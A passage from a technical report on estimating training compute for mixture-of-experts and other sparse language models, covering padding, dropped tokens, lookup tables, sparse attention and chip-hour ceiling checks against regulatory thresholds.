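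Small groups need more spare capacity because their expert loads fluctuate more relative to the average. If 1,024 tokens chose among eight experts at random, each expert would receive 128 on average, with a standard deviation of about 11. A capacity factor of 1.25 would allow each expert 160 tokens, three standard deviations above the average, so experts would rarely overflow. In a group of 128 tokens, the average is 16 and the standard deviation is nearly 4. The same capacity factor allows 20 tokens, only about one standard deviation above the average, so overflows would be frequent. GShard's small groups therefore reduce computation but lead to more dropped tokens or more padding.

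Padding adds operations only in the experts, so its effect on the model's total depends on the experts' share of that total. If the experts account for 60 per cent, a capacity factor of 1.25 adds 0.25 × 60, or 15 per cent, to the total, and a factor of 2 adds 60 per cent. In DeepSeek-V3, the routed experts account for 123 of about 250 billion operations per token, so the same factors would add 12 and 49 per cent.

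That is enough to change which side of a threshold a model falls on. For example, a model might require 8 × 10^24 FLOP by the formula, with 60 per cent of it in the experts. With a capacity factor of 1.25, the chips perform 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, still below the EU's threshold of 10^25 for systemic risk. With a factor of 2, they perform 1.28 × 10^25 FLOP, which exceeds the threshold.

Dropped tokens have the opposite effect, because the formula assumes that every token passes through all k of its chosen experts. In the case with a factor of 1.25, 14 per cent of the tokens skipped their expert. If every layer dropped the same share and the experts accounted for 60 per cent of the model's arithmetic, the formula would overstate the arithmetic done on real tokens by about 9 per cent.

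### Dropless training

Dropless training sizes each expert's calculation to the number of tokens that arrive, instead of reserving a fixed number of slots. Every token therefore reaches its expert, and no expert carries a large block of empty slots. An early example is MegaBlocks, which uses what Li, Rothermel and colleagues call block-sparsity. The calculation is divided into many small blocks, and the chip skips those that hold no tokens.

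Some padding can remain if the software rounds each expert's load up to a whole number of blocks. With blocks of 16 tokens, the popular expert in the example would need 304 slots for its 300 tokens, and the other seven would need 112 each. The total would be 1,088 slots for 1,024 tokens, or 6 per cent more than required. With thousands of tokens per expert, rounding would add so little that executed and required operations in the experts would be almost equal.

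Dropless training also seems to help the model. Li, Rothermel and colleagues ran over 2,000 training runs on models with up to 6.6 billion parameters and compared dropless routing with routing that can drop tokens. At every scale, the dropless models did as well or better. The gain was small compared with the effect of changing the number or size of the experts.

Dropless training sacrifices some speed. NVIDIA explains that chips run faster if the software can record a fixed sequence of calculations once and replay it, which requires every matrix to keep the same size. In dropless training the sizes change with each batch, and the processor that controls the chip has to wait for the new sizes before it can continue. Megatron Core supports both dropless training and a fixed capacity, so a developer's use of this software doesn't show whether the training run included padding.

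### Balancing the loads

Training methods also include measures meant to prevent uneven loads. Without them, a router tends to send more tokens to a few experts. These experts are trained on more tokens, so they improve faster, and the router then sends them still more.

The older remedy is a balancing loss, a penalty added to the error that training tries to reduce. In its common form the penalty is proportional to

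M × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_M P_M)

where fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that choose expert i (not the capacity factor) and Pᵢ is the average share that the router gives it. With one choice per token and even loads, the expression equals 1. In the example with 300 tokens for one expert and about 103 for the others, it is 1.26 if the router's shares match the fractions. Training adjusts the router to lower this number along with the prediction error.

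The newer remedy, which DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3 and its successor V4, works without a penalty. *A Theoretical Framework for Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Han and Zhong, 2026) describes the procedure. Each expert has a bias, which starts at zero. The router adds the biases to its scores and picks the experts with the highest sums. After each batch, the software lowers the bias of every expert that received more than the average number of tokens and raises the bias of every expert that received fewer, by a small step that is typically 0.001. The procedure requires one addition per expert per token, while computing each score takes thousands of operations.

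Studies disagree on which remedy produces better models. In *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, Teng, Li and Wen (2026) compared a balancing loss with biases alone in models of 746 million and 10.3 billion parameters. On seven language tests, the larger model averaged 66.3 per cent with the balancing loss and 64.3 per cent with biases, and the gap was about three points for the smaller model. But they were testing a third method of their own and tried only one or two step sizes for the biases. Li, Rothermel and colleagues found that a wide range of balancing settings worked about equally well, but that results suffered when they combined a strong penalty with biases in layers of 512 or more experts.

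The choice between the two does not directly change the compute count, because each token still uses k experts and the penalty and the biases take hardly any arithmetic. Balancing affects the count indirectly in systems with fixed expert capacity. More even loads let the developer set a lower capacity factor without dropping many tokens, so the chips process less padding.

### Waiting takes time but no arithmetic

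In large models, the experts of one layer sit on different chips. Han and Zhong point out that the next layer can't start until every token has passed through its experts in the current one. A chip whose expert receives unusually many tokens therefore delays all the others.

Suppose that each of the eight experts in the example sits on its own chip and training is dropless. One chip processes 300 tokens, while the others process about 103 each and then wait for it to finish. The chips process an average of 128 tokens in the time it takes to process 300, so they are busy for only 43 per cent of the step. The idle time adds to the cost of training but adds no operations.

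Now suppose that the same layer has fixed room for 300 tokens per expert. The step takes just as long, since every chip works through 300 slots. But the chips process 2,400 slots in total instead of 1,024 tokens, so they perform 2.3 times as much arithmetic in the experts. Both cases use the same chip hours and produce the same trained model. An estimate based on chip hours therefore reflects the extra arithmetic only if it uses the right utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, for each case.

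Much of the time in MoE training goes to work that involves little arithmetic. According to NVIDIA's measurements, matrix multiplications take about 70 per cent of the running time in Meta's dense 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but less than 50 per cent in DeepSeek-V3. When the experts are spread across many chips, sending tokens between them can take up to 60 per cent of DeepSeek-V3's training time unless the software is optimised for it.

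In a more extreme example, Wong and colleagues compared their design with PEER, an older one in which each expert is a single neuron. The PEER layers had over 150,000 experts, of which each token used 448. Both models needed about the same number of operations per token in their expert layers and predicted text about equally well after training on 1 billion tokens, but one took 26 minutes to train and the other six and a half hours.

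### Required or executed operations

Padding, repeated calculations and the one-hot tables of ones and zeros in GShard increase the number of operations executed but not the number required. Anyone reporting training compute has to choose which of the two to count.

The main argument for counting required operations is that they depend only on the model and its data. Two developers who train the same dropless design on the same tokens get the same count, whatever software they use. Their executed operations can differ widely. If one developer pads each expert to 2.34 times its even share, the experts' arithmetic more than doubles. Moving tokens with one-hot tables could add half as much again.

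Copying the router to several chips can have a similar effect. Wong and colleagues tested the same model in two arrangements. In one, every chip held a full copy of the router and scored all the tokens, so with four chips the routing arithmetic ran four times. In the other, each chip scored only its own tokens, which avoided the repetition.

Required operations are also easier for outsiders to calculate. Outsiders need the layer sizes and the number of training tokens, which some developers publish. To calculate executed operations, they would also need the capacity factor, the method of moving tokens, the group size and how many calculations the developer repeated to save memory.

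Regulators use training compute as a rough indicator of capability, and processing padding in empty expert slots doesn't make a model more capable. The Frontier Model Forum's brief excludes recomputation because it saves memory without adding capability. The brief doesn't mention padding or dropped tokens, but the same reasoning applies to padding.

Spare room improves the model because the experts process tokens that would otherwise miss them. In the example, raising the capacity factor from 1.25 to 2 adds 768 slots, but the experts process only 96 more tokens. The required operations already include the computation for those 96 tokens, and the other 672 slots contribute nothing to the model.

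One argument for counting executed operations is that multiplying by zero takes as much chip time as any other multiplication, and the compute used to train a model, read literally, includes it. A developer can also measure executed operations directly from the chips. An inspector who knows how many chips ran, for how long and at what speed can check this number without knowing anything about the model's design, but counting the required operations relies on the developer's description of the model.

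These are good reasons to record executed operations, but weaker reasons to compare them with a threshold. A developer could bring a model under the threshold by switching to better software, without changing the model's capabilities, and another could exceed it because of padding. Counting only required operations avoids both problems.

Counting training compute requires a rule for dropped tokens. In the example with a capacity factor of 1.25, the formula counts 1,024 passes through an expert, but the experts process only 884 real tokens. Strictly speaking, the required number is 884, because the capacity limit changes the results and is therefore part of the model's definition. Counting all 1,024 is simpler and can only overstate the compute. The error equals the share of dropped tokens multiplied by the experts' share of the arithmetic. If 2 per cent of tokens miss their experts and the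 experts account for 60 per cent of the arithmetic, the error is 1.2 per cent, which is small enough to ignore.

A developer who has measured executed operations can convert them. If padding is the only extra work, the required total is the executed total divided by

1 + (f − 1) × e

where e is the experts' share of the required operations. Suppose the chips performed 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP with a capacity factor of 1.25, and the experts' share is 60 per cent. The divisor is 1.15 and the required total is 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. The measured figure is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and the required one is below it.

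## Sparse designs with no single active parameter count

The formula 6 × N_active × D assumes one active parameter count fits the whole training run and nearly all the arithmetic involves weights. Some newer models break these assumptions. They may use more weights on some tokens than on others, keep parameters in tables that need no multiplication, or spend much of their arithmetic choosing which earlier tokens to attend to. Models with many zero weights pose another problem, because most chips multiply the zeros anyway.

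### Different amounts of computation for different tokens

LongCat-Flash, a language model from the Chinese company Meituan, has 560 billion parameters. Each of its MoE layers has 512 ordinary experts and 256 that return the token's vector unchanged. The router picks 12 of these 768 experts for each token, so a token can pass through zero to 12 ordinary experts per layer. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) gives a range of 18.6 to 31.3 billion active parameters per token, with an average of about 27 billion.

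These figures follow from the layer sizes. Each real expert has about 38 million weights, so 12 of them in each of the 28 layers hold 12.7 billion, which is the difference between the highest and lowest figures. The lowest figure is for a token sent only to do-nothing experts. Using eight real experts per layer adds 8.5 billion, bringing the total to 27.1 billion.

Training compute is a sum over tokens, so calculating it requires the average number of active parameters per token. Meituan trained the model on about 20 trillion tokens in the main run.

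| Parameters used in the formula | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Lowest active count (18.6 billion) | 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Average active count (27 billion) | 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Highest active count (31.3 billion) | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Total parameters (560 billion) | 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

An outsider who knew only the range might take its midpoint, 25 billion, and get a result 8 per cent too low.

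The true average has to be measured during training. Without correction, the router tends to underuse the do-nothing experts, which raises the active parameter count. Meituan prevents this with biases like those DeepSeek uses to balance expert loads, but adjusts them to move each real expert towards a target share of the tokens. The average settled at eight real experts per token in each layer after about 20 billion tokens, then stayed within 1 per cent of that. Those first 20 billion tokens are a thousandth of the run, so they hardly affect the total compute. The number of real experts still varied widely between tokens, with a standard deviation of about three.

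Measuring the finished model is a weaker substitute, because the number of real experts used per token can vary with the text. On standard tests, LongCat-Flash used more real experts for English than for Chinese or mathematics. The average measured on a text sample may therefore differ from the average over the training data.

LongCat-Flash also grew during training. Meituan trained a 14-layer model on tens of billions of tokens, then stacked two copies of it to make 28 layers. The early tokens needed about half as many operations each, which lowers the total by well under 1 per cent. If Meituan had stacked the copies halfway through training, applying the full-size count to every token would have overstated the compute by a third.

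Mixture-of-Depths varies computation by letting tokens skip whole layers. In some layers, a router selects a fixed share of the tokens to process, and the rest pass through unchanged. The developer sets this share in advance, so the average computation per token is known from the design. If half the tokens enter a layer, the arithmetic for its weights falls by half, and the number of comparisons between tokens falls to a quarter because skipped tokens are left out of all comparisons.

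Other designs have no router. In *Routing-Free Mixture-of-Experts* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), each expert switches itself on. The expert multiplies the token's vector by a small matrix, computes a score from the result and processes the token if the score passes a threshold. Experts that stay off still compute their scores, so every expert's small matrix adds to the compute for every token.

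The share of active experts also changes during training in this design. All experts can be active at the start, and a penalty then pushes the share down to a target. If every expert is active for the first 5 per cent of the tokens and an eighth of the experts are active for the rest, the average share is 17 per cent, about a third more than the finished model's 12.5 per cent. Liu and colleagues tested the design only on models with up to 870 million parameters.

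A model can also have different active parameter counts for reading a prompt and generating an answer. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on the model of that name, gives 8 billion for reading and 16 billion for generating. The model has 40 layers, and most prompt tokens need to pass through only the first 20. The later layers get their information about the prompt from the output of layer 20.

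The higher figure is the right one for training, because the model learns to predict the next token at every position and the predictions come from the last layer. The layer sizes support this. A token uses seven experts in each layer, and over 40 layers these experts alone hold 9.9 billion weights, more than the lower figure of 8 billion. For the model's 45 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP with 16 billion active parameters and half that with 8 billion.

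### Parameters in lookup tables

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters in its main network and another 196 billion in lookup tables. The tables belong to Engram, a module designed to store common word sequences such as names and fixed phrases (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*).

For each token, the software uses a fixed rule to turn the last few tokens into row numbers. It copies those rows from the tables and joins them into one long vector. Matrix multiplications then turn this vector into a value and a set of keys. The model compares the keys with the token's current vector to set how much of the value to add. If the stored information doesn't fit the context, the model adds almost none of the value.

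The arithmetic thus depends on the matrices after the lookup, not the number of rows. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has two Engram modules, each with 24 tables of about 16 million rows, and each row holds 256 numbers. Together the tables hold the 196 billion parameters, but a token retrieves only 6,144 numbers from each module. In the original design, which DeepSeek largely follows, five matrices process these numbers. At the model's width of 5,120, they hold 157 million weights per module, or 315 million in both. At six operations per weight, this comes to 1.9 billion operations per token, about 2 per cent of what the active parameters need. As with other weights, the update at the end of each batch adds negligible arithmetic.

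Applying the formula to all 748 billion parameters gives 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the threshold in California, New York and South Korea. Leaving out only the tables gives 1.5 × 10^26, still above that threshold, because the main network has 552 billion parameters. Counting only active parameters gives less than half the EU's threshold of 10^25 for systemic risk.

Cheng and colleagues tested the effect of larger tables by training two models with the same main network on 262 billion tokens each and giving the second model larger tables. This raised its total from 26.7 to 39.5 billion parameters, but both models had 3.8 billion active parameters. The formula gives 6.0 × 10^21 FLOP for both models when it uses active parameters, but with total parameters it would give 48 per cent more compute for the second model than for the first. The larger tables reduced the prediction error slightly, from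 1.622 to 1.610.

They also found that, with total parameters and compute held fixed, the best models had 20 to 25 per cent of their inactive parameters in tables instead of experts. Developers therefore have a reason to use tables even when they don't want a larger model.

The idea has spread beyond DeepSeek. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) studies Engram-type layers in a Qwen model as well as in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Small models in Google's Gemma family use per-layer embeddings, which give each vocabulary token separate vectors for different layers. Fetching these vectors takes no arithmetic, as with the input embedding table. But memory layers choose rows by comparing the token's vector with stored keys, so the count has to include those comparisons.

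Some models have both lookup tables and a variable active parameter count. LongCat-Flash-Lite, described in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026), has 68.5 billion parameters, of which 31.4 billion are in tables. Do-nothing experts make its active count vary between 2.9 and 4.5 billion. If an average of eight of the 12 selected experts are real, as in LongCat-Flash, the average active count would be about 4.0 billion.

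### Attention to selected tokens

Sparse attention reduces the compute needed for long texts by making fewer comparisons between tokens. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a model in which each token attends to at most 2,048 earlier tokens. A small selector called the lightning indexer scores all the earlier tokens, and the main attention then uses only those with the highest scores.

As a text gets longer, the selector has more tokens to score, but the number it selects stays fixed. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) therefore splits the compute for a whole text into two parts, neither of which shows up in a parameter count. The selector's compute grows with the square of the text's length, while the main attention's compute grows in proportion to the length.

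*Gated Sparse Attention* (2026) relates the selector's cost to its number of heads and their width. A head here is one of several scoring units that work in parallel. For an average token in a text of L tokens, the forward pass takes about

S × H × w × L

operations, where S is the number of layers with a selector, H the number of heads and w their width. The factor of two for each multiply-add cancels out, because an average token has only L/2 earlier tokens.

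DeepSeek-V3.2 has the same architecture as DeepSeek-V3 apart from the selectors, so the earlier figures for weights and comparisons still apply. The table below gives billions of operations per training token for texts of 131,072 tokens. It is calculated on the assumption that each of the 61 layers has a selector with 32 heads of width 128, the dimensions used in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Doubling the number of heads would double the selector's operations.

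| Part of the calculation | Full attention | Sparse attention |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications by weights | 220 | 220 |
| Main comparisons between tokens | 983 | 31 |
| Selector | 0 | 35 |
| Sum | 1,203 | 286 |

The selector thus takes slightly more arithmetic than the attention it selects tokens for. DeepSeek trains it mainly on the scores of the 2,048 selected tokens, so the backward pass can skip the other scores. If the backward pass covered every score, the selector would take nearly three times as much arithmetic.

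DeepSeek trained with sparse attention on 943.7 billion tokens at this length. That comes to about 2.7 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with 2.1 × 10^23 from active parameters alone and 1.1 × 10^24 assuming full attention. DeepSeek probably executed more operations than this, because it used a form of attention that saves memory but needs more arithmetic. If that form quadruples the arithmetic for the main comparisons, as Erdil estimates for text generation, the total rises from 286 to about 380 billion operations per token.

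Before this stage, DeepSeek trained only the selectors on 2.1 billion tokens, using full attention and keeping all other weights frozen. The frozen weights needed no backward pass in this step, so each used two operations per token instead of six. Selector training used roughly 10^21 FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the compute used afterwards.

Timings from running a trained model also suggest that selectors account for much of the computation on long texts. Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *IndexCache* that neighbouring layers choose 70 to 100 per cent of the same tokens, so most layers can reuse another layer's selection. When they removed three quarters of the selectors from a model with 30 billion parameters, the time to read a 200,000-token prompt fell from 19.5 seconds to 10.7. This implies that the selectors had taken about 60 per cent of the original time, though time is only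 a rough guide to the amount of arithmetic.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash shares selections in this way, and only eight of its 40 layers score tokens. By the formula above, adjusted for layers that merge pairs of tokens before scoring, its selectors use 1.7 billion operations per token in the forward pass for texts of 64,000 tokens and 28 billion for texts of one million tokens. The active parameters use 96 billion in both cases, so the selectors add 2 per cent to that figure for the shorter texts and 29 per cent for the longer ones.

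DeepSeek moved to the longer texts after 34 trillion of the 45 trillion tokens. But it also packs several documents into one sequence and lets tokens attend only within their own document. The selector figures are therefore upper limits, and an exact count requires document lengths as well as sequence length.

Published operation counts can understate the selector's work. A chart in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit operation and a 4-bit operation as a quarter. Selectors often use these smaller formats because they are faster. At 4-bit precision, the 35 billion operations in the table would be counted as about 9 billion. Such weighted figures are useful for comparing running costs, but they don't give the total number of operations.

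### Weights set to zero

Developers can also make a model sparse by setting individual weights to zero. A weight that stays at zero contributes nothing to the result, so only the nonzero weights require operations. But ordinary chips multiply zeros like any other number, so unless the software rearranges the calculation, they execute as many operations as they would for a dense model.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens and sets three quarters of the weights to zero. The training compute that must be counted depends on when the developer sets those weights to zero and whether the set of zero weights can change during training.

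| Zeros in the weights | Required operations | Executed on ordinary chips |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed from the start | 1.5 × 10^22 | 6.0 × 10^22 |
| From the start, but free to move | up to 3.0 × 10^22 | 6.0 × 10^22 |
| Introduced halfway through | 3.8 × 10^22 | 6.0 × 10^22 |
| Introduced after training | 6.0 × 10^22 | 6.0 × 10^22 |

If the positions of the zeros can change during training, the training method needs a way to choose which zeroed weights to restore. In the most compute-intensive case, it computes the effect of all 10 billion weights for every token, which takes 20 billion operations. The other four operations per weight apply only to the 2.5 billion nonzero weights and add 10 billion. In the last row, the finished model has 2.5 billion nonzero weights, but training used all 10 billion throughout, so counting the nonzero weights in the released model would understate the compute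 by a factor of four.

Some chips can skip zeroed weights that follow a fixed pattern, usually two in every four neighbouring weights, which is why their makers quote a second, higher peak speed "with sparsity". Skipping these weights halves the computation in the forward pass. In the backward pass, it can also halve the computation of the gradient with respect to a layer's inputs, if the pattern works in that direction too. It saves nothing on the gradient with respect to the weights, because the chip computes that by multiplying the layer's inputs by the gradient with respect to its outputs, and neither contains the zeroed weights.

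The six operations per weight therefore fall to four at best, or 4.0 × 10^22 FLOP in the example. The chip can't make use of zeros beyond two in four. To report executed operations, the developer needs to record which calculations ran in this mode, since the software may not have used it even if the chip supports it.

The table below lists the records needed to count each design's required operations. In every case, the developer also needs the number of training tokens.

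| Design | Total parameters | Active parameters in training | What drives the operations | Record that proves the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash (do-nothing experts) | 560 billion | 18.6–31.3 billion, about 27 billion on average | Real experts used per token | Log of the average number of real experts over the run |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite (do-nothing experts and lookup tables) | 68.5 billion, with 31.4 billion in tables | 2.9–4.5 billion | Real experts used per token | The same log, plus a parameter list that separates tables from matrices |
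| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (lookup tables and sparse attention) | 748 billion, with 196 billion in tables | 16 billion | Active weights, plus selectors on long texts | Parameter list, selector dimensions and document lengths |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (sparse attention) | 671 billion | 37 billion | Active weights, selected tokens and selector scores | Selector dimensions and text lengths in each training stage |
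| Example with zeroed weights | 10 billion | 2.5 billion nonzero if fixed from the start | Nonzero weights at each point in training | Schedule of the zeros and how often training computed the effect of zeroed weights |

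## Checking the count against chip hours

Outsiders can also estimate training compute from the chips instead of the model. The hardware-based estimate is

C ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

where peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in training. The formula doesn't contain a parameter count. For MoE models, it therefore gives a separate way to test whether active or total parameters describe the arithmetic.

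Developers often publish the first two inputs as a single number, such as chip hours. Epoch AI works through the example of ImageGPT, an image model that took roughly 2,500 chip-days on NVIDIA's V100. At 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 30 per cent, this comes to

2,500 × 86,400 × 125 × 10^12 × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

The peak speed is also partly an assumption, because it depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. ImageGPT's developer didn't specify this, so Epoch AI assumed 16 bits. For MedBERT, a medical language model, Epoch AI estimates the uncertainty from such missing details at a factor of four. It therefore prefers to count operations from the architecture when it has enough information.

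### The ceiling test

A chip can't run faster than its peak speed, so setting utilisation to 100 per cent gives a ceiling on the operations executed, with no assumption about efficiency. Required operations can exceed executed ones only if experts drop tokens, and DeepSeek-V3 dropped none, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. If the chip hours and peak speed are right, any count above the ceiling is too high.

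DeepSeek's main training run took 2.664 million hours on NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. For dense 16-bit arithmetic, its peak speed is 989 trillion operations per second. The ceiling is

2.664 × 10^6 × 3,600 × 989 × 10^12 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

The active-parameter estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP implies 35 per cent utilisation. DeepSeek's count of 250 billion operations per token gives 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 39 per cent. The total-parameter estimate of 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP is 6.3 times the maximum the chips could have performed.

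The true ceiling is somewhat higher, because DeepSeek ran most matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers, which in theory doubles the speed. The routers, the output layer and attention's comparisons between tokens stayed at higher precision. Even if every operation had run at 8-bit speed, the ceiling would be 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The total-parameter figure is about three times that, so it can't be the number of operations in this run.

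### DeepSeek's published utilisation

Zhao and colleagues report a utilisation of 38.94 per cent for DeepSeek-V3, which matches the 39 per cent above. The match shows that DeepSeek's figures are consistent, but it doesn't prove that the operation count is correct. Developers normally calculate utilisation by multiplying their own count of operations per token by the measured tokens per second, then dividing by the peak speed. Putting that utilisation into the hardware formula therefore returns the developer's original count.

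The same paper gives a second, higher utilisation of 43.73 per cent for the same run. Both figures assume the same throughput, 272.8 billion tokens a day, but they count operations differently. The lower figure includes only each token's comparisons with earlier tokens, for a total of 250 billion operations per token, while the higher one includes comparisons across the full text, for a total of 280 billion. Both use the chips' 16-bit peak. Measured against the 8-bit peak, the lower figure would be about 20 per cent.

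Utilisation can also be based on either required or executed operations. Debjit Paul's blog post *Understanding FLOPs, MFU, and Computational Efficiency in LLM Training* (2025) calls the first model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) and the second hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU). The hardware formula gives required operations if you use MFU and executed operations if you use HFU.

DeepSeek's published figures are for model FLOPs utilisation. To save memory, DeepSeek repeated some of attention's matrix multiplications in the backward pass. Based on the layer sizes, this adds about 7 billion operations per token, so hardware FLOPs utilisation would be about 40 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for model FLOPs utilisation. The gap would be much larger in a run with heavy padding.

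The chip hours may not be fully independent of the token count either. DeepSeek reports 180,000 chip hours per trillion tokens, and multiplying that by 14.8 trillion tokens gives exactly 2.664 million. DeepSeek may have calculated the total from its training speed instead of adding up logged hours. If so, a reader couldn't use the hours to detect tokens left out of the count.

NVIDIA provides stronger evidence. It ran the same design with its own software on 1,024 H100 chips, and each chip processed 1,412 tokens per second. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.9 million chip hours, 9 per cent more than DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek's reported hours are therefore plausible for a model of this design trained on this much data.

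### Llama 4 and gpt-oss

Meta published chip hours and token counts for two Llama 4 models. Its model card, reproduced in NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct*, lists 5.0 million H100 hours and about 40 trillion tokens for Scout, and 2.38 million hours and about 22 trillion tokens for Maverick. Both models have 17 billion active parameters, but Scout has 109 billion in total and Maverick has 400 billion.

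The table shows the ceiling test results for these models. Percentages and multiples are relative to the ceiling at the dense 16-bit peak, and the estimates use six operations per parameter per token.

| Model | Chip hours | Ceiling (FLOP) | Estimate from active parameters | Estimate from total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.664 million | 9.5 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 (35%) | 6.0 × 10^25 (6.3 times) |
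| Llama 4 Scout | 5.0 million | 1.8 × 10^25 | 4.1 × 10^24 (23%) | 2.6 × 10^25 (1.5 times) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.38 million | 8.5 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 (26%) | 5.3 × 10^25 (6.2 times) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million | 7.5 × 10^24 | token count unpublished | token count unpublished |

Maverick's total-parameter figure is impossible at either 16-bit or 8-bit speed. Scout's is impossible at 16-bit speed but would be 73 per cent of the 8-bit ceiling. The model card doesn't state which format Meta used in training, so the ceiling alone can't exclude Scout's figure. However, 73 per cent is far above what MoE training achieves in practice. NVIDIA's run of DeepSeek-V3, for example, reached 19 per cent of the H100's 8-bit peak.

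Comparing the two Llama models provides another test, without requiring a peak speed or an assumed utilisation. If operations depended on total parameters, Maverick would need 3.7 times as many per token as Scout and, at similar utilisation, 3.7 times as many chip hours. Scout took 125,000 chip hours per trillion tokens and Maverick took 108,000. These figures are much closer to what their equal active parameter counts predict, although the 13 per cent gap remains unexplained.

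The card's total of 7.38 million hours is the sum for Scout and Maverick alone. It leaves out the training of Llama 4 Behemoth, a larger Meta model that served as their teacher.

Chip hours are more than many developers publish, but they aren't a compute figure. Stanford CRFM, a research centre that scores developers on what they disclose, gave Meta no point for training compute in its *Meta Transparency Report* because the company didn't report it in FLOP.

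Outsiders can estimate the training compute of gpt-oss-120b only from chip hours. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports 2.1 million H100 hours but no number of training tokens. If the chips ran at 20 to 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, the training compute was between 1.5 × 10^24 and 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP.

With 5.1 billion active parameters, that range would imply 49 to 98 trillion tokens. Even the lower number exceeds the 45 trillion used for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The formula omits comparisons between tokens, which could explain part of the high estimate. Utilisation may also have been below 20 per cent, or the hours may include reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time generating text. The published figures aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

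The ceiling test can't rule out the count based on total parameters here either. With 117 billion parameters, the formula would reach the 16-bit ceiling at 10.7 trillion tokens and the 8-bit ceiling at 21 trillion. Without a token count, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether training passed those points.

The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, needed almost ten times fewer chip hours than the larger one. Paul's post lists 3.6 billion active parameters for it, so by the formula the larger model needs only about 1.4 times as many operations per token. The ratio of total parameters, 117 billion to 21 billion, is also too small to explain the gap. The larger model probably trained on far more tokens, which would explain why the comparison that worked for Llama 4 fails here.

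### Why utilisation is hard to guess for MoE models

Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as the typical utilisation for large training runs. That range can be too high for an MoE model. The active-parameter estimates above imply 23 per cent for Scout and 26 per cent for Maverick. Counting the compute used for comparisons between tokens would raise both figures somewhat.

Communication between chips can greatly reduce utilisation. In DeepSeek-V3, it takes about as long as the computation. If DeepSeek had done one after the other, each step would have taken up to twice as long and utilisation could have fallen to about 20 per cent. DeepSeek avoided most of the delay by computing on one group of tokens while sending another. An outsider who knows only the chip hours can't tell how much of this delay a developer avoided.

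DeepSeek split the model's layers between groups of chips, so some chips are also idle until others send their results. Zhao and colleagues measured 2.1 seconds of idle time in a 19.9-second training step, or 10 per cent. Uneven expert loads can add more.

The bottleneck also depends on the hardware. On H100s, NVIDIA spread DeepSeek-V3's experts over eight machines and found that sending tokens with standard software would take nearly half of each step. On its newer GB200 system, fast links connect all the GPUs that share a layer's experts, so communication is a smaller problem, but the CPUs can't always issue instructions fast enough to keep up with the GPUs.

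The table below shows the training speeds that NVIDIA reported in 2026 for its Megatron Core software. The last column is operations per second divided by tokens per second.

| Model | Chip | Number format | Text length (tokens) | Trillion operations per second per chip | Tokens per second per chip | Billion operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | H100 | 8-bit | 4,096 | 368 | 1,412 | 261 |
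| DeepSeek-V3 | GB200 | 16-bit | 4,096 | 857 | 3,298 | 260 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB200 | 8-bit | 4,096 | 1,048 | 4,020 | 261 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB300 | 8-bit | 4,096 | 1,233 | 4,730 | 261 |
| Qwen3, larger version | H100 | 16-bit | 4,096 | 320 | 2,132 | 150 |
| Qwen3, larger version | GB200 | 16-bit | 4,096 | 750 | 5,100 | 147 |
| Qwen3, larger version | GB200 | 8-bit | 4,096 | 919 | 6,212 | 148 |
| Qwen3, larger version | GB300 | 8-bit | 4,096 | 974 | 6,583 | 148 |
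| Qwen3, larger version | GB300 | 8-bit | 131,072 | 1,150 | 1,556 | 739 |

On the H100, these speeds are 37 per cent of the dense 16-bit peak for DeepSeek-V3 and 32 per cent for Qwen3. Real training runs may be slower, because NVIDIA forced the routers to spread tokens evenly over the experts and tuned the software carefully for each chip.

The last column supports the earlier count for DeepSeek-V3. NVIDIA included the extra prediction module, and the result of about 260 billion operations per token matches the count from the layer sizes with that module. The chips executed more operations than this because NVIDIA repeated some calculations to save memory.

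Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles the GB200's peak speed, but it made DeepSeek-V3's training only 22 per cent faster. Utilisation, measured against each format's own peak, therefore fell by about 40 per cent. Many parts of the work, such as communication and issuing instructions, don't speed up when the multiplications do.

Assuming the usual 30 to 50 per cent utilization with an 8-bit peak can greatly overestimate training compute. For DeepSeek-V3's main run, this gives 5.7 to 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, while the detailed count is 3.7 × 10^24. Using the 16-bit peak instead gives 2.8 to 4.7 × 10^24, a range that includes the detailed count.

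### Busy chips and misleading peak speeds

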